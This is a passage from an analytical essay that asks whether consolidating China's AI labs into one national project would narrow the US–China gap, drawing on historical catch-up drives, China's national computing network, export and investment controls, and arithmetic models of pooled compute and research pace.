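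| Were there rivals to merge? | Hardly any; one small institute | Yes, 26 institutes and design bureaus | No rival makers, but institutes with different skills |
| How easy was success to check? | Very easy, by a test explosion | Easy for compatibility, harder for reliability and usefulness | Easy for the first chips, harder for cost and steady output |
| How fast did the target move? | Slowly; an old design was still a deterrent | Fast; IBM replaced its family after about six years | Slowly enough for a 2019-style machine to be valuable in China |

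Ryad had the best-documented target of the three, IBM's computers. Soviet bookshops sold translated IBM manuals, and the CIA concluded that Ryad's designers had gained more from IBM's technical information than from studying its hardware. They matched the machines they were copying but were still about seven years behind, because IBM had built newer ones by then.

The arithmetic is simple if a project copies something that exists when it starts:

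lag at the finish = age of the original at the start + length of the project

The pilot project for Ryad began in 1967, two years after the first System/360 machines, and production followed five years later. This seven-year lag matches the CIA's estimate. China decided to build an atomic bomb nearly ten years after the first American test and took nearly ten more, so it finished 19 years behind. Its hydrogen bomb came almost 15 years after the American one. If China has usable EUV machines in 2031, it will be 12 years behind the first commercial chips made with ASML's machines.

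By this measure the bomb was the slowest of the three, yet it was the clearest success, because a bomb based on 1940s physics was still a deterrent in 1964. Chinese chipmakers can't buy EUV machines, so one of the 2019 type would still help them greatly in 2031. A computer loses much of its value when a better one is on sale, and an AI model loses value even faster.

The bomb is also an unrepresentative example, because people remember the drives that worked. China's twelve-year plan of 1956 gave high priority to semiconductors, computers and aircraft, along with nuclear energy and missiles, and aimed to bring China close to the level of the Soviet Union and other powers in all of these fields. China built the bombs and missiles more or less on time. It didn't get close to that level in semiconductors, and seven decades later it is running another secret drive to catch up in making them.

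Supporters of a national AI project can reasonably reply that a lab trailing the frontier also has a known target, since the best American models show what is possible. The hydrogen bomb supports this argument, because Chinese physicists built one even though the method was secret. AI labs have an easier task in some ways, because they can study the leading models directly and compare their own with published scores within days.

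The problem with the reply is that the target soon goes out of date. Suppose the best Chinese model is six months behind and Beijing orders a merger. If the new project needs 18 months to combine its staff, build a large cluster and train a model as good as today's best Chinese one, it will finish two years behind. To stay six months behind, it would have to aim for a model that no one has built yet. The separate labs avoid most of this problem by releasing new models every few months and adjusting to what others have done. Once settled, a merged lab could work in equally short cycles, and more compute might then let it gain ground. But a state that wants to announce one enormous training run has a reason to prefer long cycles.

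Success in AI is also harder to check than a nuclear explosion. Benchmarks settle some questions, but labs can train for them, and rival labs sometimes report different results for the same model. Similarly, a Ryad computer from East Germany, the ES-1040, ran IBM's operating system unmodified, an impressive result, but according to the CIA the Soviet Union still failed to give Ryad users good maintenance and software support. The managers of a national project that has to satisfy officials would be tempted to work towards whatever those officials can measure. Competing labs face the same temptation, but their customers can leave if a model only does well on tests.

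Labs that know a goal is achievable may not know the best way to achieve it. Chinese labs all knew that a model could handle very long texts, for instance, but they chose different methods. Other parts of AI development are more like the bomb programme or the EUV project, with a clear goal, few good specialists and an obvious test. One example is getting thousands of Huawei chips to train a large model without crashing. A single national team could well do that faster than half a dozen labs working separately, and its results would still be useful a year later.

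Beijing has so far roughly followed this division. It put Huawei in charge of coordinating one secret effort on EUV machines, where China had no successful competitors to lose, and it has let the model developers keep competing. It may have let them compete as much because they are privately owned as because of any theory about research.

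## Beijing's steps in 2025 and 2026: shared computing and tighter control

In 2025 and 2026, Beijing took two steps that a merger of AI labs would also involve, though it did not merge any. It began connecting the country's data centres into one network, which could bring some of the benefits of pooled compute. It also tightened its control over the labs' chips, staff, investors and exports, and the effects so far give some idea of the drawbacks of state direction.

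### The computing network and the $295 billion plan

The network grew out of "East Data, West Computing", a 2022 programme that sends computing work from the crowded eastern provinces to western ones with cheap land and electricity. In April 2026 the leadership made computing one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, electricity and others, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). The plans include eight computing hubs, ten data centre clusters and a national platform where customers can rent capacity from more than 200 providers.

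In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that officials were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres and connect them by 2028. Huawei and other Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including the AI chips. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds. The plan was still at an early stage, and Bloomberg's sources said details could change.

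Officials had already projected the $295 billion total in January 2025, as the investment they expected from new guidelines on data infrastructure, according to Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026). It comes to about $60 billion a year, while the biggest American cloud companies expect to invest $760 billion in 2026 alone. This comparison somewhat understates China's position, because data centres cost less to build there and the plan leaves out private companies.

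Those private companies spend nearly as much as the state plans to, which is an average of 400 billion yuan a year. According to BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, and Tencent invested 53 billion in the second quarter. If Tencent kept up that pace for a year, the two companies together would invest almost 340 billion. Bloomberg found it unclear how the state network would work alongside private data centres. Without those data centres, the network would pool only part of China's compute and would probably leave out the best of it.

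James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, warns that China may also struggle to fill the new centres with chips by 2028. The quota could make the problem worse. If it applies to spending on chips, the network can buy at most one yuan's worth of foreign chips for every four yuan's worth of Chinese ones, so a shortage of Huawei chips would also limit how many Nvidia chips it could buy.

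The case for the network depends more on using existing chips better. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Kendra Schaefer argues that the state can do little more to speed up chipmaking, which is now an engineering problem, but can reduce waste. Local governments had raced to build data centres, often with little regard for demand. Good chips can therefore be scarce while weaker ones sit idle in places with few customers.

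Schaefer also cites a "cloud utilisation rate" of about 28 percent in China, compared with 60 percent in the United States. She uses it to show that many Chinese organisations still run their own small data centres instead of renting from large cloud companies. The rate does not measure the share of time that chips are busy.

### One large run or many small jobs

The network can't yet assign work across the country. Pengcheng Lab director Gao Wen described three stages at the Shanghai conference in July, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). The first stage, about 70 percent complete, is to list China's computing resources in one database that updates in real time, which lets officials see chips but not assign them. In the second, over the next five years, the network should start to coordinate tasks among selected participants, either within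 one company or between cooperating firms. Jobs would move freely between providers only in the third stage, which could take one or two decades.

Even a finished network would mostly send each job to a single centre with room for it. A frontier training run is one very large job that is difficult to divide between provinces. Suppose two sites each train a copy of a trillion-parameter model on different text and, after every step, combine what they have learned. At two bytes per parameter, each site has to send 2 terabytes, which takes 40 seconds on a line that carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. If the training step takes 10 seconds, the chips spend 80 percent of their time waiting. Xinhua mentions that signals take no more than 5 milliseconds to travel between Inner Mongolia and Beijing, which matters to people chatting with a model but makes almost no difference to this kind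 of training.

Sites can cut the waiting to less than 1 percent of the time by combining their results only every 500 steps, though the copies of the model drift apart in between and it may learn less well. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres over its own network. Faster public lines would also help, and three Chinese agencies published a plan for the communications network on 26 November (Ma, 2026, *China's 2030 roadmap targets 6G, computing networks*). But training across sites is easiest when they have similar chips and a single operator, and China's network has many operators and several makes of chip.

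Many of the sites are also small. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* puts the AI capacity of Guizhou, a province that specialises in data centres, at the equivalent of about 47,000 H100s. That would be enough for a very large training run if it were all in one place, but it is spread across more than 50 data centres, so the average centre has the equivalent of fewer than 1,000.

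The national platform has more than 10,000 business users, most of whom seem to want much less computing power than a frontier lab does. *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (Xiong, 2026) describes a computing centre in the mountain city of Lichuan that serves tourism, local government and a satellite ground station. Bloomberg names healthcare, transport and city management as areas where Beijing wants to spread AI, and Semafor's *China's $300 billion plan to build more data centers* (2026) quotes an analyst who sees the whole economy as the main beneficiary.

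Local subsidies are on a similar scale. Many cities issue vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting compute. American Affairs reports that a standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, though Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. Even Hangzhou's maximum would pay for less than a fifth of the final training run of DeepSeek's V3, a 2024 model, and newer models need far more compute.

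The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 proposes to explore building "ultra-large" computing clusters, Paul Triolo notes in DigiChina. These would be more useful to a frontier lab than the rest of the policy, which is mainly about giving many users cheaper access. A lab could do a big training run on one cluster without linking distant sites, but no public report describes a cluster set aside for this purpose.

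### What the controls have cost

There is little evidence on how much state control harms the labs. The government doesn't publish how long companies wait for approvals, and labs have little reason to complain in public. The table separates documented delays from plausible harms that nobody has measured.

| Control | Documented delay | Plausible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to use Chinese chips | DeepSeek missed a planned release in May 2025 | Engineers adapt code when they could be improving models |
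| Registration of some technology transfers abroad | Six days at most for DeepSeek and MiniMax | Later or fewer open releases |
| Talks on foreign access to models | None known | Labs hold back models in case the rules change |
| Travel limits | None known | Fewer contacts abroad and harder recruitment |
| Limits on foreign investment | None known | Less money for lesser-known start-ups |
| Blocked sale of Manus | More than nine months between the announced sale and new funding | Founders set up abroad from the start |

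Officials have promoted Chinese chips by questioning companies about foreign purchases and by using subsidies and quotas. In August 2025, regulators asked companies including Alibaba and ByteDance why they needed Nvidia's H20 chips when they could buy domestic ones (Wu and Olcott, 2025, *China tells Alibaba, ByteDance to justify purchases of Nvidia AI chips*). Companies can still place orders they have to justify, but they have a reason to order less.

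The subsidies put fairly gentle pressure on labs to use Chinese chips. The city of Beijing refunds 40 percent of the cost of Chinese compute and 30 percent for foreign compute, according to American Affairs. A lab therefore pays 60 yuan out of every 100 for Chinese compute and 70 for foreign compute. Chinese chips are then cheaper only if their cost before the refund is less than about 17 percent higher for the same work. A lab whose training code runs much worse on Huawei's chips would still choose Nvidia's.

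A quota applies however badly the chips perform, and so would a refusal to let companies import better ones. Washington has agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to Chinese customers, but by June 2026 shipments hadn't begun, which Bloomberg took as a sign that Beijing was increasingly confident in its own chips. If Beijing was holding up the purchases, Chinese labs were losing compute that American rules would have allowed them. That loss could easily hurt them more than all the other controls combined, but there is no public estimate of how many chips were involved.

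DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei chips is the only case in the table where sources blame official pressure for a missed release, and even then the lab was free to go back to Nvidia's chips.

The talks of July 2026 sounded more threatening than the rules that followed. Fortune (2026) reported that the Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, which covered both open and closed models. Participants also discussed whether leaking or stealing the technology could count as a national security offence. Such a law could discourage researchers from changing jobs, because they often take knowledge of their old employer's methods with them. But the talks don't seem to have delayed the most important Chinese release of the summer, Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published later that month.

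On 16 October, the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says that foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and APIs, which connect a model to other software. The controls would apply when a company transfers the technology itself or deploys a restricted model abroad. Open-source exports would get simplified licences, and technology that is already public would be exempt. The ministry described the revision as routine, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

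Companies had to start registering some transfers on the day of the announcement. Six days later, a social media account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). This short interval is the closest thing to a measured administrative delay. But both companies are well known, and the account's operators had reason to show that the system worked. Smaller labs may wait longer, and the final rules may require a licence for some models that now need only registration.

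Chinese labs continued to release open weights in the meantime. Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 within a week of the proposal, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), and Moonshot published those of K3.1 Pro in early November. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max without its weights on 16 November, the day after the public consultation closed, but it had kept other models closed for commercial reasons, so the timing is weak evidence that the proposal influenced the decision.

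Two parts of the proposal could do more harm to research. According to EconoTimes, the proposal would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities. Models that are good at programming also tend to be good at finding security flaws, so the rules, if read broadly, could cover every new frontier model.

The export controls could also disrupt training abroad. Chinese labs use Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, and to train there they have to send their code and unfinished models out of China. The ministry has promised simplified licences for companies that operate their own computing centres abroad, but labs that rent capacity may not qualify. If those labs had to wait for a licence before each training run, they would lose compute as well as foreign customers.

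It is harder to tell how controls on people and investment affect research. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Researchers who stay home can still read American papers, but they miss the informal conversations in which others mention what didn't work. Chinese researchers abroad may also hesitate to return if they expect difficulty leaving again. But Qwen's head of coding took a job at an American lab, and travel limits may keep some others from doing the same, so the net effect on Chinese research could go either way.

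Foreign investors already need official approval in sensitive cases, and the July talks also covered restrictions on who can fund AI start-ups. Judging by DeepSeek's funding rounds, the leading labs can probably manage without foreign money, but small labs with unfashionable ideas, the kind that opponents of consolidation most want to protect, have fewer alternatives.

Manus is the clearest example of the state stopping a deal. Its founders started it in China and later moved it to Singapore. Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying the company, Chinese authorities blocked the sale, and Manus raised new money on its own in October 2026. The long uncertainty must have distracted its managers, but nobody has shown that it delayed a product. In one respect the intervention was the opposite of consolidation, because it kept Manus independent.

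American Affairs suggests that Chinese standards may cause smaller developers "months of paperwork and delays", but gives no example. The documented burden on large labs is mostly modest. The controls affect what a lab buys, who invests in it and what it sends abroad, but its managers still decide which experiments to run. A merger could be more disruptive, because officials or their appointees could make those decisions too.

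### Two readings of Chinese policy

Analysts disagree about how centralised Chinese AI policy already is. In a 2025 essay for the Jamestown Foundation, Johnson described artificial general intelligence as a top priority of an increasingly centralised planning system. The essay traces the goal from a 2017 national AI plan to an August 2025 State Council plan, which set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson expected Beijing to set more prescriptive targets for compute, model capability and the use of AI agents.

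This forecast has been more accurate for compute than for models. Beijing is now planning a national computing network with a quota for domestic technology and a completion date. But Johanna Costigan points out in DigiChina that the five-year plan approved in March 2026 encourages only the "exploration of development pathways" for general-purpose AI. In the same collection, Ben Murphy finds that the plan promises leading companies more freedom to choose their technical methods, partners and spending in state-funded projects. He warns that the plan gives few specifics, so companies may not get much of this freedom in practice.

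Some of Johnson's evidence is also consistent with a less centralised approach, in which the government chooses a national goal but lets hundreds of competitors look for ways to reach it. The essay describes a general AI contest in Inner Mongolia that drew more than 120 companies, and another in Anhui with over 300 teams.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey is more worried about centralisation's effect on innovation. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), he argues that coordination helps countries make predictable improvements but hurts them when nobody knows which technology will succeed. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones, yet Japan's coordinated companies did less well when innovation moved to software. In China, he sees licences, credit and contracts going to politically reliable conglomerates, while officials pursue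 crude targets such as patent counts.

Frey's argument fits the distinction between catching up and leading, but his evidence is about whole economies and doesn't measure delays at AI labs. He cites DeepSeek as an example of an innovative company that is vulnerable because it lacks strong political connections. State investors have since bought a small stake in it, which may protect DeepSeek from officials or give them another way to pressure it.

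According to American Affairs, the central government supports large language models, robots and practical applications rather than choosing a single approach to AI, and it lets provinces compete to attract companies. Hangzhou, for instance, pays a developer 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for a product with uses in manufacturing or heavy industry.

That is hard to reconcile with Frey's view that provincial experimentation has withered. But American Affairs notes that provinces tend to copy one another's policies. It adds that in July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

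Yu's "managed pluralism" explains how both readings can be partly right. In that account, the state plans the energy supply, data centres, domestic chips and training of specialists, and companies use these resources to compete with one another. Beijing is centralising the inputs to AI much more than the choice of what to build with them. People who expect a national project to speed progress usually assume it would centralise both.

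Central control of inputs can reduce variety even when labs are independent. Charles Sun writes in DigiChina that the government makes alignment with its goals the cheapest option rather than ordering firms to use particular chips. He asks what happens if the technical bets behind the subsidies are wrong. Six labs that all depend on Huawei's chips would still try different model designs, but a serious fault in those chips could delay all six.

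### Shared chips and separate labs

Shared compute could in principle give China much of the benefit of a merger while leaving the labs independent. The size of the benefit depends on how the labs share it. Suppose four labs put 10,000 chips each into one cluster and take turns. Each gets 40,000 chips for three months a year, which is the same amount of compute as 10,000 chips for twelve months. But a training run that would take a year on a lab's own chips could finish in three months, a large advantage when models go out of date so quickly.

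But taking equal turns doesn't give any lab more compute over the year. To train a model with four times as much compute, one lab would need the turns of the other three. Someone would have to pick that lab in advance, and if the choice was wrong, the others would have few chips left to show it. So sharing can match a merger's compute for the largest run only by taking on one of a merger's main disadvantages.

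The network could more easily run finished models for users. Each request goes to a single copy of the model, so the copies can be in different provinces and use different makes of chip. The data centres can also be fairly small. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips to run a copy of K3, so a centre with 900 suitable chips could run 14 copies.

Suppose a lab has 50,000 chips and uses half of them to serve its users. Moving half of that work to public data centres would free 12,500 chips, increasing the number available for research and training by 50 percent, from 25,000 to 37,500, without a merger or new chips of its own. DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips for its live traffic suggests that domestic hardware is good enough for serving users. The freed capacity would have helped Moonshot when it ran short of compute for K3.

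For this to work, the public centres would need chips and software that run frontier models well, and their operators would have to give the labs enough capacity. Provincial governments may prefer to keep that capacity for local companies, since they build data centres partly to attract such companies. China Mobile is due to run many of the centres and owns stakes in both DeepSeek and Moonshot, so rival labs might doubt that they would get equal treatment. Published prices and a simple queue would help, but officials would face pressure to make exceptions.

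Another policy Schaefer describes could have the opposite effect. The five-year plan encourages organisations to replace their own small data centres with large clouds such as Alibaba's and Huawei's. These clouds use chips more efficiently, but the new customers would compete for capacity with the labs that depend on the same clouds, as Alibaba's cloud customers already competed with its Qwen team.

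Trust would matter most for closed models, because a lab running one in a state-owned data centre would have to rely on the operator's staff and security to keep it secret. Under the penalties that officials discussed in July, a leak could become a criminal matter. A lab that has published its weights risks little, because anyone can already download them. If the export controls lead labs to stop publishing weights, the controls will also give those labs a reason to keep their best models off the shared network.

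## What consolidation would do to estimates of the US–China gap

Forecasts of an AI race usually express the US–China capability gap in months. A merger could change that number in two stages. Pooling compute would give the leading Chinese project a one-time gain, and the merged organisation would then improve its methods faster or slower than the separate labs had. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of both effects, although several of the inputs are guesses.

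### Measuring the gap

Analysts usually measure the gap by finding when an American model first matched a given Chinese model. CAISI, a US government testing centre, combines several benchmarks in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) using item response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of successes and failures. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so an even chance becomes about 91 percent. Epoch AI has its own combined index. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the release of the first publicly available closed model with the same score on an Artificial Analysis index. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

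| Estimate | Models | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, tests in April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, level with GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
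| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, level with Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days when its weights came out, 93 days on 3 December |

The choice of tests explains much of the spread in estimates. On three high-school mathematics contests, every model in CAISI's comparison scored at least 95 percent, and GLM-5.2 matched the American models. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. Labs can't train for questions they have never seen, so private tests are probably the better guide. Easy tests also make the gap look smaller when analysts measure it in scores instead of time. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models just 2.7 percent apart.

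The estimated gap also varies by skill. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of an American model released four months earlier, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The estimate also depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap grew from 64 days to 93 because 29 days passed without an open-weight model overtaking it. A lab that releases a major model twice a year can appear to fall behind for months and then suddenly catch up with its next release.

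All these methods measure the gap from the date an American company releases a model. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose American labs finish their models three months before releasing them, and Chinese labs one month before. The true gap is then two months larger than the public one, so Raschka's estimate of three months would become five. CAISI's tests give some idea of how much counting a restricted model can widen the gap. In a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, but Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, scored 57.2.

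The nine-month gap that reports began to mention in late November is a conditional forecast. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, had "up to nine months" in the headline. Parekh (2026), in *China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, summarises a report by The Information that DeepSeek researchers estimated the gap at three to six months in October and thought it could widen to nine if American companies completely stopped distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. In July, Liang Wenfeng gave a wider range of six to 18 months and blamed a lack of compute rather than talent, according to Li (2026) in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*.

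A six-month gap is a reasonable starting point for the calculations below. It is CAISI's latest overall estimate and is close to Raschka's estimate when adjusted for unreleased models.

### China's compute and who holds it

China had about 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, according to the earlier calculation based on Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, an article on the Russian news site ServerNews (2026), cites a figure of about 1 million H100 equivalents for this remote access in 2026 and a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

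That forecast came out in October and is probably too high now. On 19 November, the United States began requiring licences for data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil that host advanced chips for Chinese users. Existing sites have 90 days to get one. According to Parekh, Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia compute abroad and used it to train Kimi K3, and it has already cancelled a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia.

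Even China's largest data centers are small by American standards. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They used the number of cooling units in satellite images to work out how much electricity the servers could use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were installed. They estimated that the campus had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, equivalent to 81,000 H100s in total, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

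SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has the computing power of roughly 1.1 million H100s, about 14 times as much as Horinger. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. They also estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Each has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, so the total is equivalent to about 690,000 H100s. Even a project that gathered all of these chips would have only about 60 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2.

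Estimates of each Chinese company's compute are much less certain than estimates of the national total, because Chinese labs say little about their chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that DeepSeek had barely 1 percent of the world total in 2024. Its share has probably grown since then, because it raised more money in 2026 than Alibaba invested in the year to March. Alibaba and ByteDance run large clouds and presumably have several times the compute of a typical start-up, but they use much of it to serve customers.

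### What pooling is worth in months

The effects of compute and better methods multiply, so a forecaster can estimate how long better methods alone would have taken to give the leading lab the same gain as pooling compute.

Call the increase in the leading project's usable compute k, so k = 2 means twice as much. Suppose that the efficiency of methods grows a-fold a year. After t months it has grown by a factor of a^(t/12). Setting this equal to k and solving for t gives the value of pooling:

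months of algorithmic progress = 12 × ln k / ln a

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the growth in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, so a = 6. For k, imagine that the leading lab has one site like Horinger and that a merger gives it the two similar sites as well. Its compute triples, but it loses 30 percent of the total because the chips are of different makes and don't work together smoothly. That leaves k = 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, and the formula gives

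12 × ln 2.1 / ln 6 ≈ 5 months

The merged project would have the use of about 170,000 H100 equivalents, or 15 percent of Colossus 2's capacity instead of 7.

The 30 percent loss is an illustrative assumption. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that H100 equivalents compare the peak speeds of chips. They therefore leave out the time that chips spend waiting for data or recovering from faults. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects labs that train on them to be at a disadvantage. If the loss were 60 percent, k would be 1.2 and the gain would be little more than a month. A loss of two-thirds would cancel out the benefit of tripling the chips.

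Five months of algorithmic progress from pooling would take five months off the capability gap only if American training compute stayed constant. The gap is how long ago American labs reached the level Chinese labs are at now, and American labs improve by adding compute as well as by finding better methods. If their training compute doubles every year, their effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and the same pooling takes only 3.6 months off the gap. If their training compute quadruples every year, pooling takes off 2.8 months.

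The result depends even more on which lab would have led without the merger. The next table assumes that a national project gets 10 percent of the world's compute, as in the AI Futures Project's essay. The first row uses the essay's figure for DeepSeek's share in 2024. The other rows show how the gain shrinks if the leading lab has a larger share.

| Leading lab's share of world compute | Project's share | Loss from mixed hardware | k | Gain in months of algorithmic progress |
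|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (DeepSeek, 2024) | 10 percent | 30 percent | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| 3 percent | 10 percent | 30 percent | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| 5 percent | 10 percent | 30 percent | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 5 percent | 10 percent | 50 percent | 1.0 | 0 |

A small lab with excellent methods therefore has by far the most to gain from someone else's chips. The case for consolidation is stronger than the five-month example suggests, because China's best open-weight models in 2026 have come from start-ups. But that case holds only if officials give the chips to the right start-up.

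Suppose Moonshot gets 80 percent of its compute abroad and loses all of it under the new American rule. By the formula, that loss equals 12 × ln 5 / ln 6, or nearly 11 months of algorithmic progress. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to compute abroad. A merger that replaced the lost chips would be a gain of nearly 11 months relative to Moonshot in 2027, but no gain relative to Moonshot when it trained K3 in the summer of 2026. A forecaster who starts from a gap measured before the rule took effect should therefore subtract the loss before adding the benefit of a merger.

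### When the gain runs out

Against the one-off gain stands any lasting slowdown from lost rivalry, departures and bureaucracy. Suppose that efficiency would have grown sixfold a year in the separate labs but grows only fourfold in the merged one. The merged project starts 2.1 times ahead, and the separate labs would have caught up after t years, when

2.1 × 4^t = 6^t

which gives t = ln 2.1 / ln 1.5, or about 1.83 years. The gain is gone after 22 months, and from then on China would be further behind than if it had left the labs alone.

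Dividing the one-off gain by the fraction of pace lost gives a quicker estimate of how long the gain would last. An organisation whose methods improve fourfold a year progresses 23 percent slower than normal. It loses a little under a quarter of a month every month, so a five-month gain would last about 22 months. If the slowdown were 10 percent, the same gain would last more than four years.

Disruption during the merger reduces the gain. If research stops for three months while the labs combine, the five-month gain shrinks to two. One year after the merger began, the project would be almost exactly where the separate labs would have been.

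Nobody has measured how much a merger would slow a Chinese lab's research, and the drop from sixfold to fourfold is only an example. Neither the Qwen reorganisation nor the Soviet computer drive provides a figure for the formula.

### If pooled compute also speeds up research

The calculations so far include only the effect of extra compute on the size of the final training run. Labs also use compute to test ideas, and a lab that can run more experiments should find better methods sooner. The speedup won't be proportional to the extra compute, because people still have to think of the experiments, and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

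A common way to express this is to raise the increase in compute to a power below one. With an exponent of 0.3, doubling the compute for experiments speeds up research by 23 percent. In the example, k = 2.1, so research runs

2.1^0.3 ≈ 1.25

times as fast, or about 25 percent faster. A merger could then waste a fifth of its researchers' efforts and still keep the old pace, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Research slows down only if the organisational losses exceed 20 percent.

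The boost from pooled compute changes the answer a great deal. With the same 23 percent organisational loss as before, the merged project is only about 3 percent slower than the separate labs, and its five-month gain lasts more than 12 years. If the loss is 40 percent, the gain lasts 20 months. The table compares the merged project with the separate labs, in months of algorithmic progress.

| Time since the merger | 23 percent loss, no faster research | 23 percent loss, pooled compute speeds research | 40 percent loss, pooled compute speeds research |
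|---|---|---|---|
| At once | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| 1 year | +2.3 | +4.6 | +2.0 |
| 2 years | −0.5 | +4.2 | −1.0 |
| 3 years | −3.2 | +3.8 | −4.0 |
| 5 years | −8.6 | +3.0 | −10.1 |

The 25 percent is probably too high. A merger gives the leading project more chips for experiments, but it doesn't add to the number in the country. Before the merger, the other labs were using those chips for their own experiments and publishing many of the results. A forecaster who believes that rival labs mostly duplicate each other's experiments should use a figure close to 25 percent, and one who believes that the experiments are mostly different should use a much lower one.

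But the estimate of the organisational loss could be too pessimistic for a similar reason. Much of China's progress comes from outside its own labs. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes capabilities built with Chinese compute, talent and data from those obtained from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and help from American models. If half of a Chinese lab's algorithmic progress came from abroad, a merger could slow only the other half. A 23 percent loss in domestic progress would then slow the total by about 11 percent, and in the version without faster research the gain would last nearly four years instead of 22 months.

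American companies are making that protection less reliable. The Business Times reports that Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is behind schedule partly because safeguards against distillation have become more effective. As Chinese labs get less help from abroad, any effect of a merger on the pace of research inside China matters more.

### Short and long timelines

A merger looks best to someone who expects the decisive advances in AI soon. If they come within a year of the merger, the merged project is ahead in every column of the table, because it gets the pooled chips at once and the losses have little time to build up. A slow and disruptive merger is the exception, because it could use up the whole year. The rate of progress matters much more over a ten-year horizon, and in most cases a lasting slowdown of even 10 percent would outweigh the benefit of the pooled compute within the decade.

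After the merger, the project can grow only as fast as China's supply of chips. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, less than twice its size today (*Huawei Horinger*). Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, if Huawei relies on Chinese-made memory. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) think Huawei will improve substantially by 2030 but still not catch up.

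Separate labs would face the same shortage, so it isn't an argument against merging as such. But it means a forecaster can't assume the project will keep tripling its compute. In the long run, China would have to close the gap mostly with better methods, where merging carries the greater risk.

### Kaplan's account and automated research

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives reasons to put less weight on the one-off gain and more on the pace of research. Kaplan writes that better algorithms produced most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than outsiders had usually estimated.

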